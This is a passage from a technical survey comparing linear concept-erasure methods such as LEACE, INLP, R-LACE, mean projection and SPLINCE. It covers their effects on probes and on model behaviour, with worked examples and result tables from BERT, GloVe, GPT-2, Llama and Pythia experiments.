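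For larger k, deleting any set of k directions is optimal if a is a linear combination of them. The other k − 1 directions don't change the best achievable loss, which is consistent with the BERT result that deleting 100 directions with R-LACE hid gender no better than deleting one.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, put INLP and R-LACE into one framework, in which a predictor and an eraser take turns. They score a concept by its recoverability, meaning how much the best probe improves on the best constant guess:

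recoverability = loss of the best constant guess − loss of the best probe.

Erasure means bringing this score to zero. With a logistic probe and the same set of allowed edits, minimising recoverability is exactly R-LACE's objective, because the constant guess has the same loss whatever the edit. INLP also alternates between fitting a predictor and editing the representations, but each edit projects out the current predictor's weights instead of choosing the projection that would reduce recoverability most. Pont and Garth therefore treat INLP as a procedural counterpart of this game, not an exact solution to it.

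For a least-squares probe, Pont and Garth define recoverability as aᵀΣ⁻¹a, or wᵀa. They describe LEACE separately, by the condition that the edited representations have zero covariance with the label. Recoverability is zero exactly when this covariance is zero.

Their experiments also allow an indirect check on R-LACE. If it finds a, it amounts to mean projection, and a newly trained linear classifier should do about as well after it as after LEACE. Pont and Garth erased an unwanted concept from four data sets and measured the main task's accuracy in whichever group had the lowest:

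| Data | LEACE | R-LACE | INLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird photographs | 13.7% | 14.6% | 27.9% |
| Biographies | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Tweets | 50.5% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| Online comments | 52.6% | 53.3% | 55.6% |

LEACE and R-LACE are within one point of each other on every data set. This is what one would expect if the angle between R-LACE's direction and a were small, but it doesn't measure that angle. INLP did better on the bird photographs, possibly because it erased the concept less completely. By Pont and Garth's measure, 6.9% of the concept's linear predictability remained after INLP.

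The agreement between adversarial and covariance-based erasure is strong evidence that a is the direction that must be removed to defeat linear probes. It is not independent evidence that the network itself uses a, because both methods start from the same representations and labels. LEACE and R-LACE both send a to zero, but their edits can still differ. R-LACE is limited to orthogonal projections, as mean projection is, so it may change the representations more than LEACE does.

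The probe's scoring rule also matters. Logistic loss and squared error lead to a, but a game scored by accuracy might have a different solution. He and colleagues note a similar limit for scores that measure how well a probe ranks pairs of examples, because a probe may still rank them better than chance when the class means are equal.

Linear probes are unusually easy to defeat all at once, because a single condition on the class means is enough. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the adversarial game to nonlinear probes based on kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. An eraser trained against one kernel hid gender from probes that used that kernel, but probes that used other kernels could still recover it.

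## What successful erasure does not show

LEACE and mean projection both send the covariance direction a to zero, so after either edit no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. However, the concept may survive in a form that these losses don't measure, and the edit may also remove other information. The first problem affects every linear method, so it is no reason to prefer one direction over the other. The second depends on the direction removed, and it is the main argument against the covariance direction.

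### Equal means and accuracy

Giving the classes equal means limits how low a probe's loss can go, but not how accurate the probe can be, as the earlier example of six numbers showed. If erasure leaves the numbers 1, 1, 1 and −3 in one class and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the other, a threshold at zero is right 75% of the time. Rarer and more extreme outliers allow higher accuracy. With 99 values of 1 and one of −99 in the first class, and the same values with opposite signs in the second, the same threshold is right 99% of the time.

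Convex losses do not reveal this because they are larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. If a logistic probe multiplies the eight numbers by 0.5, its average loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, because the two outliers add more loss than the other six points remove. The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, is a borderline case. It is zero for a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and otherwise equals the amount by which the score falls short of 1. On these numbers it averages exactly 1 for every weight from 0 to 1. A support vector machine with no penalty on its weights could therefore reach 75% accuracy with a loss no lower than a constant guess's.

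A weak signal can also remain without affecting accuracy. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, the signal may never be strong enough to change a probe's guess, so accuracy stays at 90% even though the loss falls. Accuracy is the usual way to report erasure, but it can differ from linear guardedness in both directions, so it makes sense to report the loss as well.

On GloVe, outliers hardly mattered, since the linear classifiers that Haghighatkhah and colleagues trained after mean projection were close to chance.

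### What nonlinear probes recover

Matching the class means can leave the classes with different spreads or shapes. If one class has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −3 and 3, both means are zero, but a probe that squares its input separates the classes perfectly.

Real representations contain a lot of information that nonlinear classifiers can still use after linear erasure. Haghighatkhah and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict gender from the edited GloVe vectors. Its accuracy was 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after one mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues' nonlinear probes were more than 90% accurate after R-LACE.

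Two recent papers on nonlinear erasure measured what LEACE leaves behind. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) used GloVe vectors, BERT's vectors for biographies, and vectors for tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) used representations from the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts it erased were gender in biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The last three rows of the table are averages over the 13 models.

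| Source | Representations and concept | Nonlinear probe after LEACE | Chance or majority rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | GloVe, gender | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | BERT biographies, gender | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | Tweets, race | 84.5% | 50.0% |
| Avitan and colleagues | Biographies, gender | 74.3% | 53.9% |
| Avitan and colleagues | Responses, safety | 73.2% | 51.0% |
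| Avitan and colleagues | Answers, sycophancy | 69.3% | 56.0% |

Before the erasure, probes predicted gender from the BERT vectors with 99.4% accuracy and race from the tweets with 88.0%, so LEACE reduced their accuracy very little. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, which rises with the effort a probe needs to predict the labels. LEACE did make gender harder to learn from the biographies, raising the description length from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, but their own nonlinear method raised it to about 190.

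The gap between 98.6% and 74.3% for gender is probably due more to differences between the probes than between the models. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their probes on about 260,000 biographies, while Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 examples. A nonlinear probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on the accuracy that a better or longer-trained probe could reach.

Results also varied by model. Nonlinear probes were at the majority rate after LEACE in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. Three of these were sycophancy in the three Qwen 2.5 models. In Mistral 7B, the probe still detected sycophancy 92.0% of the time, against a majority rate of 55.1%.

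Avitan and colleagues tested how much of the signal remaining after LEACE comes from differences in variance between the two classes. They projected out the two directions along which the variances differed most. Average accuracy on sycophancy fell from 69.3% to 56.3%, almost the majority rate. It fell less on safety (to 62.5%) and gender (to 68.7%). Differences in variance along two directions therefore account for nearly all of the signal LEACE left for sycophancy, but only part of what it left for safety and gender.

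To remove the rest, MANCE, the method that gives the paper its title, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation to make the probe less accurate, but only along directions in which similar, unedited representations also vary. Applied after LEACE and the variance step, it brought the accuracy of new probes to within two points of the majority rate on average. Avitan and colleagues say this result doesn't guarantee that kinds of probe they didn't use would do as poorly. Saillenfest and Lemberger instead learn an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match. To reduce the accuracy of gender prediction on the biographies to 55.9%, they kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

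These results don't favour either the probe weights or the covariance direction. Mean projection and LEACE leave the same information for a binary label, so an ideal nonlinear probe would do equally well after either. INLP removes more directions but had no consistent advantage. On GloVe, it left more gender information than mean projection did. In the experiments of Avitan and colleagues, it left somewhat less information about the three concepts than LEACE did (about 14 to 16 points above the majority rate, compared with 18 to 19 for LEACE).

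### When the concept correlates with something else

The choice of direction matters much more for what an edit removes besides the concept. Suppose a task label t, such as profession, and the concept label z, such as gender, are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and have correlation ρ. The network stores each label on its own axis, so the representation is x = (t, z).

The concept's covariance with the task coordinate is ρ, and its covariance with its own coordinate is 1. The covariance direction is therefore

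a = (ρ, 1).

The feature covariance Σ has 1 on the diagonal and ρ off it. Multiplying Σ by (0, 1) gives (ρ, 1), so the least-squares probe weights are

w = (0, 1).

The probe uses only the concept's own axis, whereas the covariance direction tilts towards the task, more so as the concept and the task become more correlated.

LEACE subtracts the vector a, scaled by the probe's score, which here is z. This leaves (t − ρz, 0), whose first coordinate has variance 1 − ρ². If the labels agree for 90% of people, ρ = 0.8 and 36% of the task feature's variance remains. Mean projection shrinks the feature further because the amount it subtracts depends on the position along a, which includes part of the task feature as well as the concept.

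| Edit, with ρ = 0.8 | Variance left in the task coordinate | Share of the concept's variance that a new linear probe can explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the probe weights | 100% | 64% |
| LEACE | 36% | 0% |
| Mean projection | 13% | 0% |

Profession can still be predicted after projecting out the probe weights, but so can gender, because guessing gender from profession is 90% accurate.

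LEACE doesn't prevent that guess either. When t = 1, the edited task feature is 0.2 if z = 1 and 1.8 if z = −1, and when t = −1 all the signs are reversed. The feature always has the same sign as t, so a threshold at zero still predicts the concept with 90% accuracy, even though the class means are equal. With ρ = 0.5, doubling the edited values gives the same numbers as the accuracy example, 1, 1, 1, −3 and −1, −1, −1, 3, so correlated labels can produce such outliers without any odd data points. A little noise in the representation would blur the 0.2 values and weaken this effect, but it would also make the task harder to read.

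The reverse was true of the four points used earlier, whose two coordinates shared noise. Their covariance direction was (0, 1), the axis along which a point moves if only its label changes, and the probe weights were tilted away from that axis.

A general rule covers both cases. Let c be the concept's own axis, meaning the direction in which x would move if only the concept changed, and write

x = cz + the contributions of everything else.

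The covariance direction is c plus the covariance of everything else in the representation with the label z. It lies along c if nothing else correlates with z. If a probe reads the concept exactly, its output can't depend on anything else, so its weight vector w is perpendicular to every other contribution. The weight vector lies along c if the network stores those contributions at right angles to c.

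In the two-label example, the axes are at right angles but the labels correlate, so the probe weights w lie along the concept's own axis c, but the covariance direction a does not. In the shared-noise example, the noise is uncorrelated with the concept but the axes are not at right angles, so only a lies along c. A trained network probably has both correlated labels and axes that are not at right angles, in which case both a and w can differ in direction from c. For example, if x = (t, z + t) and the correlation between z and t is ρ = 0.8, then c is (0, 1), a is (0.8, 1.8), which is 24 degrees from c, and w is (−1, 1), which is 45 degrees from c.

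An experimenter can't determine which case applies from representations and concept labels alone. In the two-label example, the task may merely correlate with the concept, or changing the concept may itself move a point by 0.8 along the first axis for every 1 along the second, which would make (0.8, 1) the concept's own axis. Both explanations fit the same points and labels, so they give the same Σ, a and w. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.

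### The case against trained probes

In the two-label example the least-squares probe ignores the task feature. The max-margin probes that Kumar and colleagues studied may use such a feature to increase their margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Kumar and colleagues count a feature as belonging to the concept if it would change when the concept in the input changed. An ideal erasure method would delete those features and leave the task's features alone. They then make the probe's job as easy as possible with two assumptions, and add a third that causes the trouble:

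1. The representation is frozen and has two separate blocks, one with the task features and one with the concept features.
2. The concept features alone are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept label perfectly.
3. Among the training points closest to that probe's boundary, the task features also separate the two concept labels.

Under these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin probe always gives the task features some weight.

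For example, suppose each point has coordinates (task, concept). The points with label 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and the points with label −1 are (−1, −1) and (1, −2). A probe that uses only the concept coordinate classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the closest points to its boundary. Giving the task coordinate some positive weight moves the boundary away from (1, 1) and towards (−1, 2), which was farther away. The margin is largest, about 1.34, when the weights are proportional to (1, 2).

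The third assumption is the crucial one here. Kumar and colleagues prove that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when the concept occupies a single feature. The two-label example violates the third assumption because people whose labels disagree are just as close to the boundary as everyone else. Even a max-margin probe would put all its weight on the concept in this example.

The tilted weights cause the problems with INLP described earlier, irreversible mixing and a representation that can shrink to zero. The theorem about INLP also covers the extreme case where the probe puts no weight on the concept features. The first projection would then damage the task features and leave the concept untouched.

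A separate theorem covers adversarial training in which the representation is frozen and a trainable linear layer is added on top. The layer's output goes to a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. There is always a flawed layer that still uses the concept features, limits the adversary to the same accuracy as the ideal layer, and gives the task classifier a larger margin. The adversary's accuracy therefore does not distinguish the two layers. The theorem also gives conditions under which the flawed layer does better on the combined training objective, so training would favor it. The main condition is a fourth assumption, that the task and concept labels agree on the points closest to the ideal task classifier's boundary.

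Trained networks may not meet these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on three real text datasets and used sums of GloVe vectors for a synthetic one. In each dataset, they varied how often the task and concept labels agreed.

One test of INLP starts with a task classifier trained only on inputs with the same concept label, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. Erasure should not affect this clean classifier. A test of adversarial training compares the resulting classifier's accuracy with a clean classifier's on inputs whose labels break the usual pattern. A large gap means that the adversarially trained classifier relies on the concept.

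| Task | Concept | Clean classifier after many INLP rounds, labels correlated | Reliance on the concept after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance | Reduced, but far from zero |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Writer's gender | Below 60% accuracy | No significant reduction |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | Writer's race | Below 60% accuracy | No significant reduction |
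| Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Chance | Introduced where ordinary training had none |

INLP did damage faster when the labels agreed more often. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On the synthetic set with 80% agreement, Kumar and colleagues checked the classifier when its accuracy began to fall, which is when a careful user would stop. At that point, changing only the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

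These results are a direct problem for amnesic probing with INLP. The clean classifiers did not use the concept, but they got worse after INLP removed it, so an experimenter would have wrongly concluded that they did use it.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. Only part of their argument applies to covariance methods.

The theorem about max-margin weights doesn't apply to covariance-based erasure, because those weights depend on the points near the boundary, whereas the class means depend on all points. If (1, 1) and (−1, 2) are equally common in the small example, the class means are (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). The covariance direction then lies exactly on the concept axis, and LEACE leaves the task coordinate unchanged. With a binary label, LEACE and mean projection also avoid repeated shrinking, because they remove one direction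 and stop.

The mixing does carry over, for a simpler reason. The covariance direction contains some of the task whenever the task and the concept correlate across the whole data set. In a version of the two-label example where the task feature can take intermediate values, two people can both have a task coordinate of 0.5 but have different concept labels. With a covariance direction of (0.8, 1), LEACE moves one person's task coordinate to −0.3 and the other's to 1.3. A clean classifier that uses only the sign of the task coordinate now treats them differently because of the concept. LEACE would therefore fail the basic check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, that erasure should not make a clean classifier use the concept.

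The theorem about adversarial training doesn't apply to R-LACE directly, because R-LACE has no task classifier in its objective. But R-LACE's exact solution for one direction is mean projection, so it has the same mixing problem.

Researchers disagree about what erasure should achieve. In the two-label example, the ideal result for Kumar and colleagues is (t, 0), which removes the concept's own feature and leaves the task feature untouched. A linear probe can still predict the concept from (t, 0) with 90% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiment on contradictions, where probe accuracy after adversarial training fell no further than about the rate at which the two labels agreed. The result (t, 0) fails the standard of linear guardedness, and no edit can meet both standards when the task correlates with the concept.

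The right standard depends on the purpose. Keeping gender out of a hiring model, even where it can be inferred from profession, requires guardedness. Testing whether a model uses its gender feature requires removing that feature and leaving the profession feature alone. A covariance method can mislead in this test because it may also alter the profession feature.

### Erasing a concept while preserving a task

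*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proposes a compromise called SPLINCE (SPLICE in some versions of the paper). It keeps the condition for linear guardedness and adds a condition that protects a chosen task. If b is the vector of covariances between the representation and the task label, SPLINCE finds the smallest edit with

Pa = 0 and Pb = b.

The solution has the same three steps as LEACE, but the projection in the middle step is oblique so that it preserves b. A solution exists as long as a and b are not parallel.

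In the two-vector formula, LEACE maps b to b − a(w·b)/(w·a), so it meets SPLINCE's extra condition of preserving b only if w·b = 0. Since w·b is the covariance of the concept probe's score with the task label, the two methods make the same edit exactly when that score doesn't correlate with the label, whether or not a and b are perpendicular.

In the two-label example with ρ = 0.8, b is (1, 0.8), and SPLINCE turns x into

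(1, 0.8) · (t − 0.8z)/0.36.

SPLINCE restores the covariance with the task to its original value of 1. It does this by multiplying t − 0.8z, the quantity LEACE also leaves, by a larger factor and writing part of the result into the second coordinate. The best linear prediction of the task therefore explains 36% of its variance after either edit. SPLINCE also moves the points much further, with an edit size of 4.56 compared with 1.64 for LEACE. Most people with t = 1 end up at (0.56, 0.44), but those whose labels disagree end up at (5, 4). The size of the SPLINCE edit grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

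The paper proves that whenever two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier is retrained with a penalty on its weights or can't be retrained, as with the later layers of a language model.

The experiments cover both situations. For retraining with a penalty, one test used BERT to identify professors from their biographies while erasing gender, and another detected toxic comments while erasing the language they were written in. The task label and the erased concept were correlated to varying degrees in the training data but uncorrelated in the test data. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and mean projection (or its multiclass equivalent) by a wider margin, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing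 group.

In the main test on frozen models, Llama models continued sentences about people in various jobs with "he" or "she". Each job has a stereotype score, which is high for plumbers and low for nurses, and a factual score, which separates words such as "waiter" and "waitress". The aim was to erase the stereotypical information while preserving the factual information. The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" (1 means no effect). The mean projection column uses the version of that method for continuous scores.

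| Model and score | Original | Mean projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

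All three edits nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. Mean projection weakened the effect of factual gender the most and LEACE weakened it less, as in the two-label example. The factual effect was strongest after SPLINCE in every model, but it rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by about 30% in Llama 3, so keeping a covariance fixed does not ensure that a model's behaviour stays the same.

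In another test, models had to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to, and SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of three Llama models. The paper also applies the method to photographs of faces in which smiles and glasses usually went together. When SPLINCE erased smiling and preserved glasses, it tended to lighten the area around the eyes of people without glasses and darken it for people with them. The edits therefore exaggerated the feature they were meant to preserve, which fits the large factors in the two-label example.

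The paper reports other limits. SPLINCE prioritizes preserving the task's covariance over keeping the edit small, so it can distort representations badly, and it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. There is no theory yet of when preserving this covariance should improve results. The user also has to choose the task in advance and provide labels for it, which is natural for a profession classifier but much less so for a general language model.

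### When erasure must delete everything

Erasing a binary concept removes one direction, and erasing a concept with k classes removes at most k − 1. Erasing a concept made up of many numbers can remove far more. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in medicine in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, where they wanted to know what a model learns from a patient's raw data beyond what an expert's summary contains. One approach is to treat the whole summary as the concept, erase it, and see what is left.

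Their example has a representation of four independent features and a summary with one number for each feature. The summary contains the first feature exactly. Its other three numbers are noisy copies, whose correlations with the originals are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The covariances between the representation and the summary now form a 4×4 matrix C instead of the single vector a, and erasure requires PC = 0. C has an inverse because every feature correlates with its copy, and multiplying both sides by that inverse gives P = 0.

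Exact LEACE therefore replaces every representation with the same constant vector. The last two features are erased too, although they share only 9% of their variance with the summary. This result is unavoidable because P = 0 is the only matrix that meets the condition. Linear guardedness allows no correlation in any direction, however small, so a correlation of 0.01 would have had the same effect.

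The problem is even harder to avoid with real data, because unrelated quantities almost always have small nonzero covariances in a finite sample. If the summary has at least as many independent numbers as the representation and the sample is large enough, erasure fitted exactly to those covariances would delete the entire representation, even if the summary were pure noise.

Tello Ayala and colleagues also predicted each feature from the summary by least squares and subtracted the prediction. This is the oracle version of LEACE, which needs the true summary for every new patient. The remainder still explains 91% of the variance of each weakly related feature and 51% of the variance of the feature with a correlation of 0.7. Both edits remove all covariance with the summary, but the oracle version can calculate exactly how much to subtract for each patient. LEACE uses only the representation,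 and in this example it has to remove everything to guarantee that the summary is removed.

Their own method does not guarantee linear guardedness. It finds the directions that the representation and the summary share, measures the correlation along each, and removes only the directions whose correlation is above a threshold. In the example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the two strongly shared features and leaves the two weakly shared ones intact.

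They tried this on hospital records, predicting which patients would stop taking antidepressants. The summary consisted of demographics and psychiatric codes selected by clinicians, and the raw data included codes for all kinds of care. At one hospital not used in training, a model using only the summary ranked a patient who stopped above one who continued 56.5% of the time. Adding what remained of the raw data after the removal raised this to 61.3%, close to the 61.9% of a model that used all the raw data. Linear probes still partly recovered the psychiatric codes from what remained, and nonlinear probes recovered more. The linear probes ranked pairs of patients correctly 64% to 69% of the time, down from 87% to 93% before the removal.

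## What happens to a model's behaviour when each direction is removed

A probe can't show whether a network uses a concept, so amnesic probing removes the concept and measures how the network's behaviour changes. The result depends heavily on the removal method, and some published conclusions have changed when a different method was used.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues applied amnesic probing to BERT. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's final representations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before the removal.

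Almost any edit makes a network worse, so a drop in accuracy is little evidence on its own that the network used the removed property. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated each test, removing the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage as INLP, the test gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. They also restored the property by attaching a vector for the true label to each edited representation and retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

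| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

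A linear probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the majority class. But removing this information didn't harm the model's predictions, so the prediction layer doesn't seem to use it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed the predictions.

The first row is much harder to interpret because BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Kumar and colleagues' experiments add to the doubt because INLP damaged classifiers that had never used the erased concept.

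Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the three grammatical tests with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Each method had its own random control, which removed as many directions as the method did:

| Property removed | INLP (random control) | Mean projection (random control) | LEACE (random control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
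| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, two of the three properties failed the test because random removal did more damage than INLP did. One of them, part of speech with 45 classes, had passed in the original study. INLP needed 765 directions this time instead of 585, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to chance factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. All three properties passed easily with mean projection or LEACE.

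These results support the original claim that BERT uses grammar to predict words, but they suggest a much smaller effect. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowers performance by 7 points, compared with 87 in the original result. Mean projection lowers it by 15 points, although it removes the same covariance directions as LEACE, so about half of its effect comes from how it edits the representations. When BERT had to predict hidden words, LEACE also reduced performance less than mean projection did for all three properties.

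LEACE and mean projection also did more specific damage than INLP. After they removed the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs didn't change. INLP lowered accuracy on verbs by 10 points and on nouns by 16. All three methods did the most damage to function words, such as determiners and conjunctions. This makes sense because predicting a function word depends mostly on grammar, while predicting a noun also requires knowledge of its meaning.

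Giving back the true labels raised accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations after INLP. The retrained layer gets labels that the original never had, and 97% is higher than the original 94%, so this control is lenient. The reported figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say other runs gave similar results.

### Which layer uses part of speech

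An earlier test in *LEACE* edited one layer of BERT at a time to remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags. After 20 rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a linear probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that the differences between 18 class means can span.

INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The paper concludes that the effect of part of speech on word prediction is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP's peak is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP removed so much other information.

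The second point is convincing, but the first has an alternative explanation. An edit at layer 3 leaves nine layers in which BERT can recompute the part of speech, for example from the word's identity, which LEACE mostly leaves in place, while an edit at layer 11 leaves only one. An edit in an early layer could therefore have a weak effect because BERT recovers the information, even if its predictions depend on it.

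### Erasure at every layer

Concept scrubbing makes this kind of recovery harder because it edits every layer in turn. *LEACE* used it to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia language models. It fitted the edits on about four million tokens labelled by a software tagger and evaluated them on another four million. As a control, it removed the same number of randomly chosen directions at every layer. The comparison method was full-rank spectral attribute removal (SAL), which is the same as mean projection when the label is binary.

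The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
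| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and 2.55 with SAL. Both methods remove the directions in which the representations covary with part of speech, so the extra 1.51 bits with SAL measure harm to other information. Unlike SAL, LEACE uses the correlations between components and preserves the overall mean, which avoids some of this harm. If the experimenters had used only SAL, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

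Some of LEACE's own effect must also be damage beyond the loss of part-of-speech information. A model that ignores context and predicts tokens from their frequency alone would score 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this baseline after LEACE. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should at least match the baseline, so small distortions probably add up from layer to layer.

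### Removing a single direction

For a binary concept, one can remove the probe weights and the covariance direction separately and compare the effects. An informal experiment posted online did nearly this for gender in GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The experimenter trained a linear probe on sentences about men and women, using representations from about halfway through the model's 48 layers, and then set every representation's component along the probe weights to the median. A new probe was still 90% accurate, down from 95%, and GPT-2's output barely changed.

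Removing a single direction found by R-LACE had a much larger effect. It lowered a new probe's accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The cosine between this direction and the probe weights was 0.6. R-LACE's ideal solution is the covariance direction. If the direction it found was close to that, removing the probe weights left about 80% of the distance between the class means.

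The experimenter first misread the result because two plots had swapped titles. The post said that the classes lay furthest apart along the probe weights, which made it puzzling that removing this direction hardly changed GPT-2's behaviour. The classes are actually separated most cleanly along the probe weights but lie further apart along R-LACE's direction. With the titles corrected, most of the puzzle went away, and the experimenter later found a satisfying explanation in Haghighatkhah and colleagues' paper on mean projection.

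The evidence on pronouns is thin, with only three completions per prompt. The effect of removing R-LACE's direction also may not be specific to gender. Removing it from GPT-Neo, a similar model with 125 million parameters, damaged the model's writing on every topic.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* compared the methods more systematically in 2023, using Llama-2-7B-chat. The dataset consists of pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. The weights of a logistic probe identified the more pleasant scenario about 83% of the time, the best result of any method. But when the experimenters added each direction to the model's representations to make its writing more positive or negative, the logistic weights worked worse than the other methods in later layers.

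They also projected out each direction and trained a new classifier on separate examples. Projecting out the logistic weights made no visible difference to the new classifier. Projecting out the difference of class means worked about as well as LEACE. Accuracy stayed somewhat above 50% after both because the edits were fitted on different examples from those used to train the new classifier.

In the comments, the experimenters suggest that logistic regression had learned spurious correlations that help it classify but don't affect later layers. That is possible, but the noise-cancelling part of a probe's weights would produce the same pattern even without spurious correlations.

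*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a mean-difference direction associated with derailed responses. Derailments fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. The paper also fitted a ridge probe, which classified test items about as well as the mean difference. The mean differences fitted on the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, but the ridge probe directions had a cosine of only 0.29, so with this little data the probe weights were mostly noise.

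### When the removed concept is still there

Removing a direction can test whether a model's behaviour depends on a concept only if the concept is gone afterwards. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by training a new probe after each edit. The main experiments used small sequence models trained on tasks whose correct internal state is known, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity). After one probe direction was removed, a new probe was within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

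The behavioural effects varied. A Transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested lost almost a third of its accuracy, while models trained on parity lost at most 5%. Jiang argues that neither result shows whether the model needs the concept. In Jiang's example, a network stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The label is still fully available, but a later layer fails if it uses the first copy and is unaffected if it uses the second.

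The covariance direction in this example is (1, 1). Projecting it out sends every point to (0, 0), so it removes both copies at once.

Jiang's own remedy is to repeat the removal with INLP and compare the drop in accuracy with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. On parity and a similar task, the models lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy after INLP in nine of ten model-task combinations, and at most 4% after removal of a random subspace. The models therefore seemed to depend almost completely on the concept, although earlier they had seemed not to need it.

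These figures probably include some damage to information other than parity. Parity is a binary label, so mean projection or LEACE would have to remove only one direction, whereas INLP usually removed between 66 and 100 of the 128. In one run, however, the model still solved the task after INLP had removed 23 directions and a new probe was at chance, so it must have used some trace of parity that the linear probe missed.

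### What a large effect implies

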